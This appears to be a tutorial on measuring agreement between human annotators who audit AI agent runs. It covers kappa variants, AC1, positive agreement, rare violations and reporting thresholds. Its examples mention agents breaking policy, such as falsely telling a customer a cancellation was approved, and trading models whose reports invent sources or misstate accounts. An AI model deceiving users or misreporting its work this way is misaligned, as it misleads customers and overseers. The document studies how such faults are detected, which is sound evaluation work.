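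1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the audit, putting each back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all four runs of every task drawn, with both annotators' labels, and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting kappas is the standard error.

*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses the same approach for medical scans, drawing patients at random and keeping every observation from each one.

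The design effect is a rule of thumb for how much this matters. It multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + r(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike the labels within a task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four runs per task and r = 0.3, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The standard error for A and B rises from 0.072 to about 0.10, and the interval widens to between 0.38 and 0.77.

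Ignoring clusters can also lead a test to find a difference between kappas that are equal. Vanbelle simulated pairs of truly equal kappas and tested whether they differed. When the labels within a cluster were strongly alike (a similarity value above 0.3), tests that ignored the clusters found a difference much more often than the intended 5% of the time. An auditor who compares annotators' agreement before and after training could make this mistake.

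If five agents each attempt all 50 tasks, resampling tasks as clusters, with all five agents' runs of each task kept together, shows how much kappa depends on the choice of tasks, but not how well A and B would agree about a sixth agent. Resampling agents would address that question in principle, but five clusters are far too few for a dependable answer. Vanbelle's simulations used at least 20. With so few agents, calculating kappa separately for each one is more informative.

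### More than two categories and levels of severity

The formula also works for three or more categories. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both annotators chose the same category. To calculate chance agreement, the auditor multiplies the two annotators' frequencies for each category and adds the products.

Suppose the codebook requires A and B to grade each violation as minor or serious. The violation totals stay the same, but they can now also disagree about severity.

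| | B: none | B: minor | B: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 140 | 14 | 6 | 160 |
| A: minor | 6 | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| A: serious | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 30 | 20 | 200 |

The annotators agree on 164 runs, so p_o = 0.82. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.626, and kappa is 0.52.

This calculation counts all 36 disagreements equally. In an audit, however, a disagreement between pass and serious is more troubling than one between minor and serious. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) extended the statistic so that some disagreements can count more than others. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with each disagreement multiplied by its weight. Linear weights are proportional to how many levels apart the two labels are, and quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that number.

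| Distance between labels | Runs observed | Runs expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 164 | 125.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One level apart | 26 | 46.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Two levels apart | 10 | 28.0 | 2 | 4 |

With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 26 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 46 and the expected disagreement is 46.8 × 1 + 28 × 2 = 102.8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 46/102.8 = 0.55. With quadratic weights, the totals are 66 and 158.8, and weighted kappa is 0.58. The linear version is fairly easy to interpret because it compares average distances between labels. A and B were 0.23 levels apart on average (46/200), compared with 0.51 for unrelated labels (102.8/200).

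The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Vanbelle and colleagues describe two experts who classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 and were one level apart on the other ten. These counts give a kappa of 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* compares how patients and physical therapists rated exercises on a five-level scale, and reports 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A reader who saw only the higher figure might overestimate how well the raters agreed.

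*Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both weighted and unweighted kappa when some disagreements matter more than others. An auditor should also choose the weights before seeing the labels, since it is otherwise tempting to pick weights that make agreement look better.

The two standard weighting schemes may not fit an audit, because both assume that the step from "none" to "minor" is as large as the step from "minor" to "serious", although the levels are only ranked. An auditor may care far more about missing a serious violation than about any other error. Cohen's method allows custom weights, such as 5 for "none" against "serious" and 1 for the other disagreements, but the auditor has to justify those numbers. Weighted kappa also needs a fairly large sample. According to Banerjee and colleagues, simulations suggest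 that a trustworthy confidence interval requires at least 16 times the square of the number of categories, which is 144 items for three levels and 400 for five.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Several similar coefficients differ from Cohen's kappa mainly in how they define chance agreement. Scott's pi uses the same formula but calculates the label frequencies from both annotators' labels combined. A and B together assigned 400 labels, of which 90 (22.5%) were "violation". Chance agreement is therefore 0.225² + 0.775² = 0.651, and pi is 0.570, almost the same as kappa.

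The two statistics diverge when the annotators use the labels at very different rates. Suppose A flags 20 of 200 runs and B flags the same 20 plus 60 others. They agree on 70% of the runs, but kappa is 0.29 and pi is 0.20. Critics have argued that kappa gives annotators a higher score for differing in this way. Artstein and Poesio think this objection is overstated, and say the choice should depend on what the auditor means by chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement between the two people who produced the labels, while pi estimates it for any two annotators drawn from the same population. If A and B will label the whole audit themselves, kappa is a reasonable choice. Pi suits an auditor who wants to know whether other people could apply the codebook consistently. Neither statistic explains why B flagged four times as many runs as A, so the auditor still needs to find out.

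Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two annotators. It requires the same number of labels for every item, but different people may supply them. Fleiss developed it for a study in which six psychiatrists, drawn from a pool of 43, diagnosed each of 30 patients. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three annotators flag a run and the third passes it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the run scores one-third. Chance agreement is calculated from everyone's labels combined. Fleiss' kappa suits a project like *CUA-Recovery*, in which ten students shared the labelling and no single pair covered everything. If the same three people label every run, an extension of Cohen's kappa can instead keep each person's label frequencies separate.

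Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa for two annotators equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein therefore advises researchers to state which kappa they used. For example, the 0.85 that Fei and colleagues report for three experts must be an average over pairs or one of the extensions, because Cohen's original statistic compares only two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures because it handles any number of annotators, missing labels and disagreements of different sizes. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all annotators' labels combined, with a small correction for sample size. Alpha is a good choice when three annotators divide an audit and some runs get two labels and others three. The calculation leaves out runs with a single label because there is no other label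 to compare it with. Artstein and Poesio warn that different ways of measuring the distance between labels give different alphas for the same data, so an alpha is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports the distance measure used.

The table applies all four statistics to the original 200 trajectories.

| Statistic | Annotators | Frequencies used for chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
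| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Each annotator's own | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Scott's pi | Two | Both annotators' combined | 0.651 | 0.570 |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number per item, possibly different people | Everyone's combined | 0.651 | 0.570 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Everyone's combined, corrected for sample size | 0.650 | 0.571 |

When two annotators label every item and flag similar numbers of runs, the choice of agreement coefficient hardly matters. It matters more when the annotators change, some labels are missing, or the annotators' label frequencies clearly differ.

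### What kappa leaves out

Cohen's kappa requires categories that cover every case and do not overlap, so that each annotator gives each item exactly one label. Audit codebooks often break this rule. For example, an agent that cancels a booking against policy and then tells the customer the airline approved the cancellation has both violated the policy and made a false statement. If annotators must choose one label, one may choose the violation and the other the false statement, and the auditor will record a disagreement even though both annotators saw both faults. The usual solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each fault and calculate a kappa for each, as Nepal and colleagues did with their labels.

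Kappa is also the same whichever annotator is right. In the original table, kappa is 0.57 and A and B disagree about 30 runs. If A is right about all 30, then 20% of all runs contain a violation, and B raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 violations. If B is right about all 30, then 25% of all runs contain a violation, and A missed 20 violations and raised 10 false alarms.

A single kappa for a mixed set of runs can be high even when agreement on part of the set is poor. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that addressed the question. It was only 0.10 for the evasive replies the character gave when it had not understood, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent, which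 kept the overall figure high, but they could not consistently say which evasive replies were better.

The same could happen in an agent audit that combines easy and difficult domains. Suppose nearly all the retail runs are clean and nearly all the airline runs contain a violation. Two annotators could reach a high kappa just by labeling mostly by domain, even if they disagreed about which few airline runs were clean. Calculating kappa separately for each domain would expose the problem, although each estimate would have a wider confidence interval because it used fewer runs.

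## Kappa when the audited behaviour is rare

In the worked example of 200 trajectories, the annotators flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the runs. Serious misbehaviour by a deployed agent may occur in one run in fifty or fewer. At that rate, two careful annotators can agree on 96% of runs and have a kappa of only 0.35. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such results reflect a flaw in kappa or a weakness in the labels.

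### The same annotators at two violation rates

Suppose annotators A and B each catch 80% of violations and clear 98% of harmless runs. Their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to miss a violation whether or not A caught it. They label two sets of 10,000 runs each. Violations occur in 50% of the runs in the first set and 2% of the runs in the second.

| | Violations in 50% of runs | Violations in 2% of runs |
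|---|---|---|
| Both flag the run | 3,202 | 132 |
| Only A flags it | 898 | 224 |
| Only B flags it | 898 | 224 |
| Both pass it | 5,002 | 9,420 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Chance agreement | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.35 |

In the second set, each annotator flags 3.56% of the runs. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0356² + 0.9644² = 0.931, and kappa is (0.955 − 0.931) / (1 − 0.931) = 0.35.

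The annotators are equally accurate in both sets, but the second contains only 200 violations. Each annotator catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 harmless runs, so more than half of their violation labels are false alarms. Because the errors are independent, A and B have only about four false alarms in common.

Kappa falls faster as violations become rarer. It is 0.62 when 10% of runs contain a violation, 0.52 at 5%, 0.35 at 2% and 0.22 at 1%. When violations are rare, false alarms lower kappa more than missed violations do. If A and B caught every violation in the second set but still flagged 2% of harmless runs, kappa would rise only to 0.49. If they still missed a fifth of the violations but flagged just 0.2% of harmless runs, it would reach 0.71. An auditor who wants better agreement about a rare behaviour might therefore start with the codebook's counterexamples, which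 show annotators what not to flag.

### The AStockArena audit of trading agents

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited 13 language models that traded ten Chinese stocks with simulated money. Each model started with one million yuan and could trade three times a day for 82 trading days, which produced 3,198 decisions in total. Programs compared the models' reports with their orders and account records. Two authors with degrees in economics or finance then independently labelled the trades on four further checks. In the table, a "gap" is either a confirmed fault or a case the annotators could not decide from the saved records.

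| Check | What counts as a fault | Items | Gaps in final labels | Same label | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The report invents or distorts a source, or its sources contradict the trade | 1,384 | 28.8% | 95.8% | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Key facts | The report ignores important facts | 1,384 | 44.3% | 97.2% | 0.943 | 0.944 |
| Account | The report misstates holdings, cash or profit | 1,384 | 11.8% | 95.9% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
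| Coherence | Nothing adequately explains the step from one trade in a stock to the next | 1,293 | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.483 | 0.938 |

For the key-facts check, the annotators listed the important facts in the news and company documents available at the time, without seeing the model's report or its trade. They froze this list before checking whether the report dealt with each fact. Where their labels differed on any check, they resolved the difference with two outside practitioners from a financial technology company. Counting the programs' checks as well, 73% of the 1,070 occasions when a model traded had at least one gap.

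The annotators gave the same label about equally often on all four checks, but kappa for coherence is only about half as high as for the others. Coherence gaps are rare, so chance agreement is high. (Account gaps are fairly rare too, but 517 trades got a third label because the report contained no account statement to check. That spread the labels out and kept chance agreement lower.) The counts for coherence were:

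| | B: coherent | B: gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coherent | 1,184 | 67 | 1,251 |
| A: gap | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| Total | 1,189 | 104 | 1,293 |

Observed agreement is (1,184 + 37) / 1,293 = 0.944. Chance agreement is (1,251 × 1,189 + 42 × 104) / 1,293² = 0.892. Kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) = 0.48, or 0.49 if the different kinds of gap count as separate labels.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. In 27 of the 37 gaps that both annotators flagged, neither could reach a verdict because the saved materials were insufficient. Without those 27 pairs of trades, observed agreement is still 94.3%, but kappa falls to 0.20. At least one annotator flagged 82 of the remaining pairs as only partially coherent, and both flagged ten. Liu and colleagues trace the disagreements to uncertainty about how serious a reasoning flaw had to be to count.

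The annotators also differed in strictness. A called 15 pairs partially coherent and B called 77. The joint review gave that label to 60 of the 72 disputed pairs. The difference would have affected conclusions about particular models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no coherence gaps by A's labels, but had them in 6.9% of cases by B's. For Qwen3 235B, the rates were 7.5% and 25.0%.

### The two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two puzzling properties of kappa in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). The first, which the 2% example shows, is that kappa can be low when one label dominates, even though the annotators almost always agree.

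The second concerns annotators who use the labels at different rates. In an earlier example, A flagged 20 of 200 runs and B flagged the same 20 plus 60 others, which gave a kappa of 0.29. Suppose instead that each flags 50 runs, 20 of them in common. They still agree on 140 of the 200 runs, but kappa falls to 0.20 even though they are now equally strict, because two people with similar totals would agree more often by chance.

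This second effect is often small. In AStockArena, kappa would have been 0.477 instead of 0.483 if A and B had split their 72 coherence disputes evenly. Kappa therefore barely reflects that one of them found five times as many partially coherent pairs as the other.

### PABAK and AC1

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to kappa that stay high when one label dominates. One of them, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), replaces the two agreement counts in the table with their average and does the same with the two disagreement counts. Each annotator then appears to flag half of the runs, so chance agreement is always 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2p_o − 1. For the set with 2% violations, PABAK is 2 × 0.955 − 1 = 0.91. With two labels, PABAK equals the coefficient S described earlier.

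The statistician Kilem Gwet developed another alternative, AC1, and presented it as a more stable coefficient in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet assumes that each annotator is certain about some runs and flips a fair coin to label the rest. Agreement counts as chance agreement only if a coin flip was involved, and a flip produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how many runs involve a flip, so Gwet approximates their share as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of runs that the two annotators flag. The approximated share is 1 when they flag half of the runs and approaches 0 when nearly every label is the same. Chance agreement is half of that share, 2π(1 − π), and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. In the 2% set, chance agreement is 2 × 0.0356 × 0.9644 = 0.069 and AC1 is (0.955 − 0.069) / (1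 − 0.069) = 0.95.

PABAK and AC1 make the labels look excellent because the annotators agree about thousands of harmless runs. But B flagged only 132 of the 356 runs that A flagged in that set, or 37%. If the audit report listed A's violations, a second expert would reject nearly two out of three.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why this happens with AC1. The quantity 2π(1 − π) is also the rate at which two annotators with the same label frequencies would disagree if they labelled independently. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as a label becomes rarer. In an audit, their extreme example would be two annotators who each flag ten of 100 runs, with none in common. They agree on 80 runs, the fewest possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is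 0.76.

AC1 also depends on the number of labels available. In the general formula given in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the number of labels grows. Adding a third label that nobody uses, such as "cannot determine", would raise AC1 from 0.65 to 0.76 in the set with 50% violations.

### Positive and negative agreement

An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is the probability that, when one annotator flags a run, the other flags it too. Negative agreement is the same probability for runs that an annotator passes. If both annotators flag *a* runs, both pass *d*, and they disagree on *b* + *c*, the formulas are:

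positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

The formulas average over the two annotators, who may flag different numbers of runs. For the 2% set, positive agreement is 264 / (264 + 448) = 0.37 and negative agreement is 0.98. The last column of the table shows what would result from randomly shuffling B's labels across the runs.

| Measure | 50% violations | 2% violations | 2% violations, B's labels shuffled |
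|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Positive agreement | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Negative agreement | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Shuffling destroys all the information in B's labels, but AC1 barely changes. Positive agreement drops to 0.04 and kappa to 0.

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend these two figures to doctors. In their example, two rheumatologists decide whether joint damage has progressed in 46 patients and agree on 38. When they see progression in 80% of the patients, kappa is 0.45. Positive agreement is 89%, but negative agreement is only 56%, so a second opinion is most useful when the first doctor sees no progression. A single overall figure could not have shown this.

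Positive agreement also distinguishes results in AStockArena that have similar AC1 values. For the coherence check, it is 74 / 146 = 51%. Without the 27 undecidable pairs it falls to 22%, while AC1 remains 0.94. The 51% is also an average of two very different rates, since B flagged 88% of the gaps that A found, but A flagged only 36% of those that B found.

Liu and colleagues also had two language models label coherence, and compared their labels with the final human labels on 1,290 pairs of trades. The models had similar AC1, at 0.92 for GPT-6 Pro and 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra. Their positive agreement on gaps, which machine-learning researchers call F1, differed much more, at 44% for Pro and 69% for Astra. An auditor who wanted a model to find incoherent trades would therefore have good reason to prefer Astra.

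Positive agreement has its own weaknesses. It does not correct for chance, so two annotators who each flag half of the runs at random would score 50%. It also depends on prevalence, as the table shows, and in a small sample it is calculated from very few runs.

### Whether agreement should depend on prevalence

Vach defended kappa in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005). Vach and Gerke argue that critics have exaggerated the problem of kappa's dependence on prevalence, since any reasonable measure has to take both agreement and prevalence into account. If two annotators each pass 90% of runs, they must agree on at least 80% of them, so 80% agreement is the worst possible result. If each passes half, they could disagree on every run, so 80% agreement is much more impressive.

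*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* gives another reason to take a low kappa seriously, by relating kappa to how much labelling errors weaken an association that researchers are trying to measure. In an audit, this might be the association between the choice of agent and the violation rate. Suppose one agent breaks the rules in 2% of runs and another in 4%. Annotators as accurate as A and B would report about 3.6% and 5.1%, so the twofold difference would appear as 1.4-fold. If the true rates were 25% and 50%, they would report 21.5% and 41%, which is still close to a twofold difference. Labels from the same annotators are therefore less useful for comparing agents when violations are rare.

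Critics reply that kappa doesn't measure what many users want to know. De Vet and colleagues compare it to measuring how well a set of scales can tell people apart. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters among adults, whose weights vary widely, but it makes newborn babies hard to tell apart. Kappa similarly relates the annotators' errors to the variety in the sample. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis needs the probability of agreement itself.

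*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements, varying the number of possible answers, the difficulty and how often one answer was correct. They reasoned that lucky guesses produce as many right agreements as wrong ones, so they defined true reliability as observed agreement minus twice the wrong agreements.

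Kappa greatly underestimated reliability in sessions where one answer was correct 99% of the time. It averaged 0.04, while true reliability averaged 0.56 and AC1 averaged 0.62. Across all sessions, observed agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 for 72% and kappa for 31%. AC1 was closest to the true value on average, with a typical error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for observed agreement and 0.32 for kappa.

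These results depend on the definition of true reliability, which gives full credit for agreeing correctly on the common answer. For A and B, true reliability is 0.78 when half of the runs contain a violation and 0.95 when 2% do. The labels as a whole are more reliable by this definition when violations are rare, because the annotators are better at clearing harmless runs than at catching violations, and nearly all the runs are harmless. But the share of one annotator's violation labels that the other confirms falls from 78% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues also caution that visual judgements do not represent all tasks. The people judging the bars did not know how common each answer would be, whereas an auditor reading agent runs usually expects few violations.

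The choice of measure therefore depends on which labels an audit will use. The high negative agreement is relevant if the auditor wants to release the runs that both annotators passed, but positive agreement matters more if the result is a list of violations or a misbehaviour rate. For rare labels, kappa is usually close to positive agreement when the annotators flag similar numbers of runs. In the 2% set, kappa is 0.35 and positive agreement is 0.37, so the low kappa roughly reflects how well the annotators agree on violations, despite their 96% overall agreement.

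### Oversampling suspected violations

A random sample of 200 runs from the 2% set would contain about four violations. A and B would each flag about seven runs and would both flag only two or three of the same ones, far too few for a useful estimate of positive agreement. Auditors can get more violations into the sample by drawing heavily from runs that look suspicious.

Suppose an automatic judge marks 400 of the 10,000 runs as suspect, and these include 160 of the 200 violations. The auditor draws 200 runs from the suspects and 200 from the other 9,600. About 81 of these 400 runs, or 20%, are violations. If A and B are as accurate as before, their kappa in this sample will be about 0.67, almost double the 0.35 for the full set. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a guide to planning reliability studies, suggests balancing positive and negative cases for this reason. The higher kappa is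 useful for checking whether annotators can tell violations from harmless runs, but it overstates the agreement to expect in routine auditing.

To estimate agreement for the full set, the auditor weights each run by the number it represents, as Im did when estimating the automatic evaluators' performance. Each suspect run in the sample represents two runs, and each unsuspected run represents 48. Adding up the weights gives an estimated table for all 10,000 runs, from which the auditor can calculate kappa and positive agreement. The large weights make the result imprecise. If A and B both flagged one of the 200 unsuspected runs, that run would add 48 to the estimated number of shared violation labels, when the real total is about 132. Drawing more unsuspected runs reduces this problem but gives the annotators more to read.

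The calculation also assumes that A and B are equally accurate on both kinds of run. Suspect runs probably include more borderline cases, so annotators may make more errors on them. Annotators may also flag more runs if they know the sample was selected for likely violations, which is a reason to mix the two groups and not tell annotators which runs are suspect.

Some studies check agreement only on the selected cases. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 469 questions about cancer patients' records. In 115 cases the agent's answer differed from the experts' consensus, and a senior haematologist classified each difference by type and seriousness. A second doctor independently classified 46 of them, and the two doctors' severity ratings, on a three-level scale, had a kappa of 0.80. Checking only these cases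 saved the second doctor time, because answers that matched the consensus had no error to classify. But the second doctor saw none of the other 354 answers, so the kappa doesn't show whether two doctors would pick out the same answers as wrong.

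## What counts as sufficient agreement and what to report

An auditor whose annotators reach a kappa of 0.57 has to decide whether the labels are good enough to use. Researchers often look up the kappa on a scale of verbal grades or compare it with a minimum such as 0.8. Both the grades and the minimum come from sources with narrower purposes.

### Where the scales come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known grades for kappa, six in all, from "poor" for values below 0 to "almost perfect" for values above 0.80. They wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists gave the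 same diagnosis to 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans. The kappa values, 0.21 and 0.30, are both "fair" on the scale, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

The stricter minimum of 0.8 comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a remark in his 1980 textbook. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is below 0.8, so researchers may miss a real relationship. This reason applies to an audit that tests, say, whether agents that skip checks also make more false statements, but it is less relevant to a simple count of violations. Computational linguists nevertheless adopted 0.8 as a general rule, applied it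 to kappa as well as alpha, and treated values from 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable.

Krippendorff later tied the minimum to the research problem. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on four levels from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Resampling the ratings gave an estimated 1% probability that the true value was below 0.7 and a 95% probability that it was below 0.8. The ratings are therefore adequate for a problem that requires 0.7 but not for one that requires 0.8. Hayes and Krippendorff describe 0.76 as modest, although it would be "substantial" on the older scale.

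Some current guides use the older bands as a pass mark. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* explains how to prepare human labels for testing an automatic judge. Experts label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail. If kappa is below 0.61, they revise the criteria and repeat the process until kappa reaches that level. The guide describes 0.61 as the standard for substantial agreement, but its bands differ from the original ones.

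| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Chrome for Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Poor |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect, but check that the task is not too easy |

Fifty samples are too few for such fine distinctions. If two experts each label half of them as failures and their kappa is exactly 0.61, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.83, which covers "poor" to "almost perfect" on Chrome's scale.

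### The case for a fixed minimum

A shared minimum level of agreement makes audits easier to compare. In the 1990s, researchers who labelled dialogue defended their work with several statistics that were hard to interpret or compare. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged them to adopt kappa, as content analysts had done. A reader who has a common measure and minimum can make a rough first judgement of an audit without studying its codebook. Artstein considers the consensus around 0.8 reasonable for this purpose, but he warns that one value cannot describe a whole labelling project.

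With a minimum, a team also knows when to stop revising the codebook. Setting it in advance limits wishful thinking, because an auditor who has already seen a kappa of 0.45 can usually find a reason why that is enough. The AGI Company's *Calibration*, a guide to judging AI agents, recommends not expanding a labelling project until agreement clears a stated minimum, because the extra labels would otherwise add mostly noise. But the company would set the minimum according to how serious errors would be in the deployment, and sees no reason to place it at the edge of a verbal band.

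### Why one number does not fit every audit

Equally good annotators can pass or fail any fixed kappa threshold, depending on how common violations are. The two annotators whose kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.35 as violations became rarer would meet Chrome's minimum in the first audit but not in the second.

How an auditor counts disagreements can matter just as much. The newspaper ratings have an alpha of 0.76 when close ratings get partial credit, but 0.48 when every disagreement counts in full. The number of categories also matters. Annotators A and B had a kappa of 0.57 when they only marked violations and 0.52 when they also graded severity.

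The result also depends on who does the labelling. Artstein gives figures for five annotators who judged whether computer-generated sentences expressed the intended meaning. Alpha was 0.80 for the best-matched pair and 0.59 for the worst-matched. With the same guidelines and sentences, a project that employed only the first pair would have met Krippendorff's minimum, while one that employed only the second would have fallen below even the tolerable range.

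The consequences of errors also differ. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes, makes the general point that what counts as good agreement depends on what people will use the assessment for. If an airline uses violation labels to choose runs for its engineers to read, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of their time. A handful of wrong labels could do more harm if the airline uses them to decide whether to withdraw the agent. A kappa of 0.5 might be adequate for the first use but not for the second.

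### Whether the conclusion survives the disagreement

An auditor can ask whether agreement is high enough for a particular conclusion rather than in general. Krippendorff (2004), in *Reliability in Content Analysis*, recommended testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and experimenting to see how unreliable data affect the conclusions. In an audit, the simplest experiment is to repeat the analysis with each annotator's labels separately.

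Suppose annotators A and B each label 200 runs from agent P and 200 from agent Q, and the auditor wants to know which agent breaks policy more often. The table shows two possible results. In the first, the disagreements are scattered. In the second, they follow a pattern: P often skips a required check but still reaches the right outcome, which only A counts as a violation, and Q often makes a false promise and then corrects it, which only B counts. In both cases, a third annotator upholds half of the disputed flags for each agent.

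| | Scattered: P | Scattered: Q | Patterned: P | Patterned: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Only A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B flags | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Both pass | 150 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Violation rate, A's labels | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Violation rate, B's labels | 20% | 30% | 15% | 35% |
| Violation rate, final labels | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

Both audits have the same kappa, 0.73, and the same final rates. Kappa for each agent is also the same in both, at 0.69 for P and 0.76 for Q. In the scattered case, Q breaks policy more often whichever labels the auditor uses. In the patterned case, A's labels show no difference between the agents, while B's show that Q breaks policy more than twice as often, so the reported gap of ten points depends on how the third annotator decided. A reader who saw only kappa and the final rates couldn't tell the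 two cases apart.

A conclusion that holds despite the raters' disagreement may still be uncertain because of sampling. With 200 runs per agent, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap is about 2 to 18 points, even if every label is right.

The same labels may support one conclusion and not another. In the AStockArena audit, both annotators found more coherence gaps for Qwen3 235B than for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the labels support that comparison. They don't establish whether Haiku had any gaps, because only one annotator found any.

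This test cannot detect mistakes that both annotators make. An auditor who chooses the conclusion after seeing the labels can also pick one that passes, and writing down the planned comparisons beforehand prevents that. Other people may reuse the labels for purposes the auditor never considered, such as tuning an automatic judge, and a general minimum for agreement gives them some protection. An auditor can use both, with the minimum helping to decide when the codebook is ready and the test helping to decide which findings to publish.

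### Random and systematic disagreement

Scattered disagreements did less harm in the example because they affected both agents equally. Reidsma and Carletta showed a similar difference in a machine-learning simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with a known correct label from one of five categories. They then made 200 versions of the labels, corrupted to imitate human error, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items with the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

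When the errors were random, the network could avoid reproducing them even at very low kappa. It scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was sometimes right where the simulated annotator was wrong. When the annotator instead overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and it appeared more accurate than it was because the test labels had the same bias. If the items' features predicted the labels very strongly, this happened only when kappa was below about 0.55. With moderate or strong relationships, it happened at kappa values that researchers usually accept, and with weak ones it could happen even above 0.8.

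An auditor runs this risk by tuning a judge on one annotator's labels and testing it on more labels from the same person. Artstein objects that Reidsma and Carletta used only artificial errors, which show that the problem is possible but not that it occurs in real labelling. The size of the effect in agent audits is therefore unknown, but one-sided disagreement certainly occurs in them.

One example is *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs. Two AI researchers independently labelled 185 trajectories for five kinds of failure. Kappa was almost the same for losing track of the current stage of the task and for responding ineffectively to a problem the agent had recognised. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts.

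| Failure | Both flag | Only annotator 1 | Only annotator 2 | Neither flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the stage | 27 | 10 | 11 | 147 − 10 = 137 | 0.65 |
| Ineffective recovery | 31 | 21 | 3 | 130 | 0.64 |

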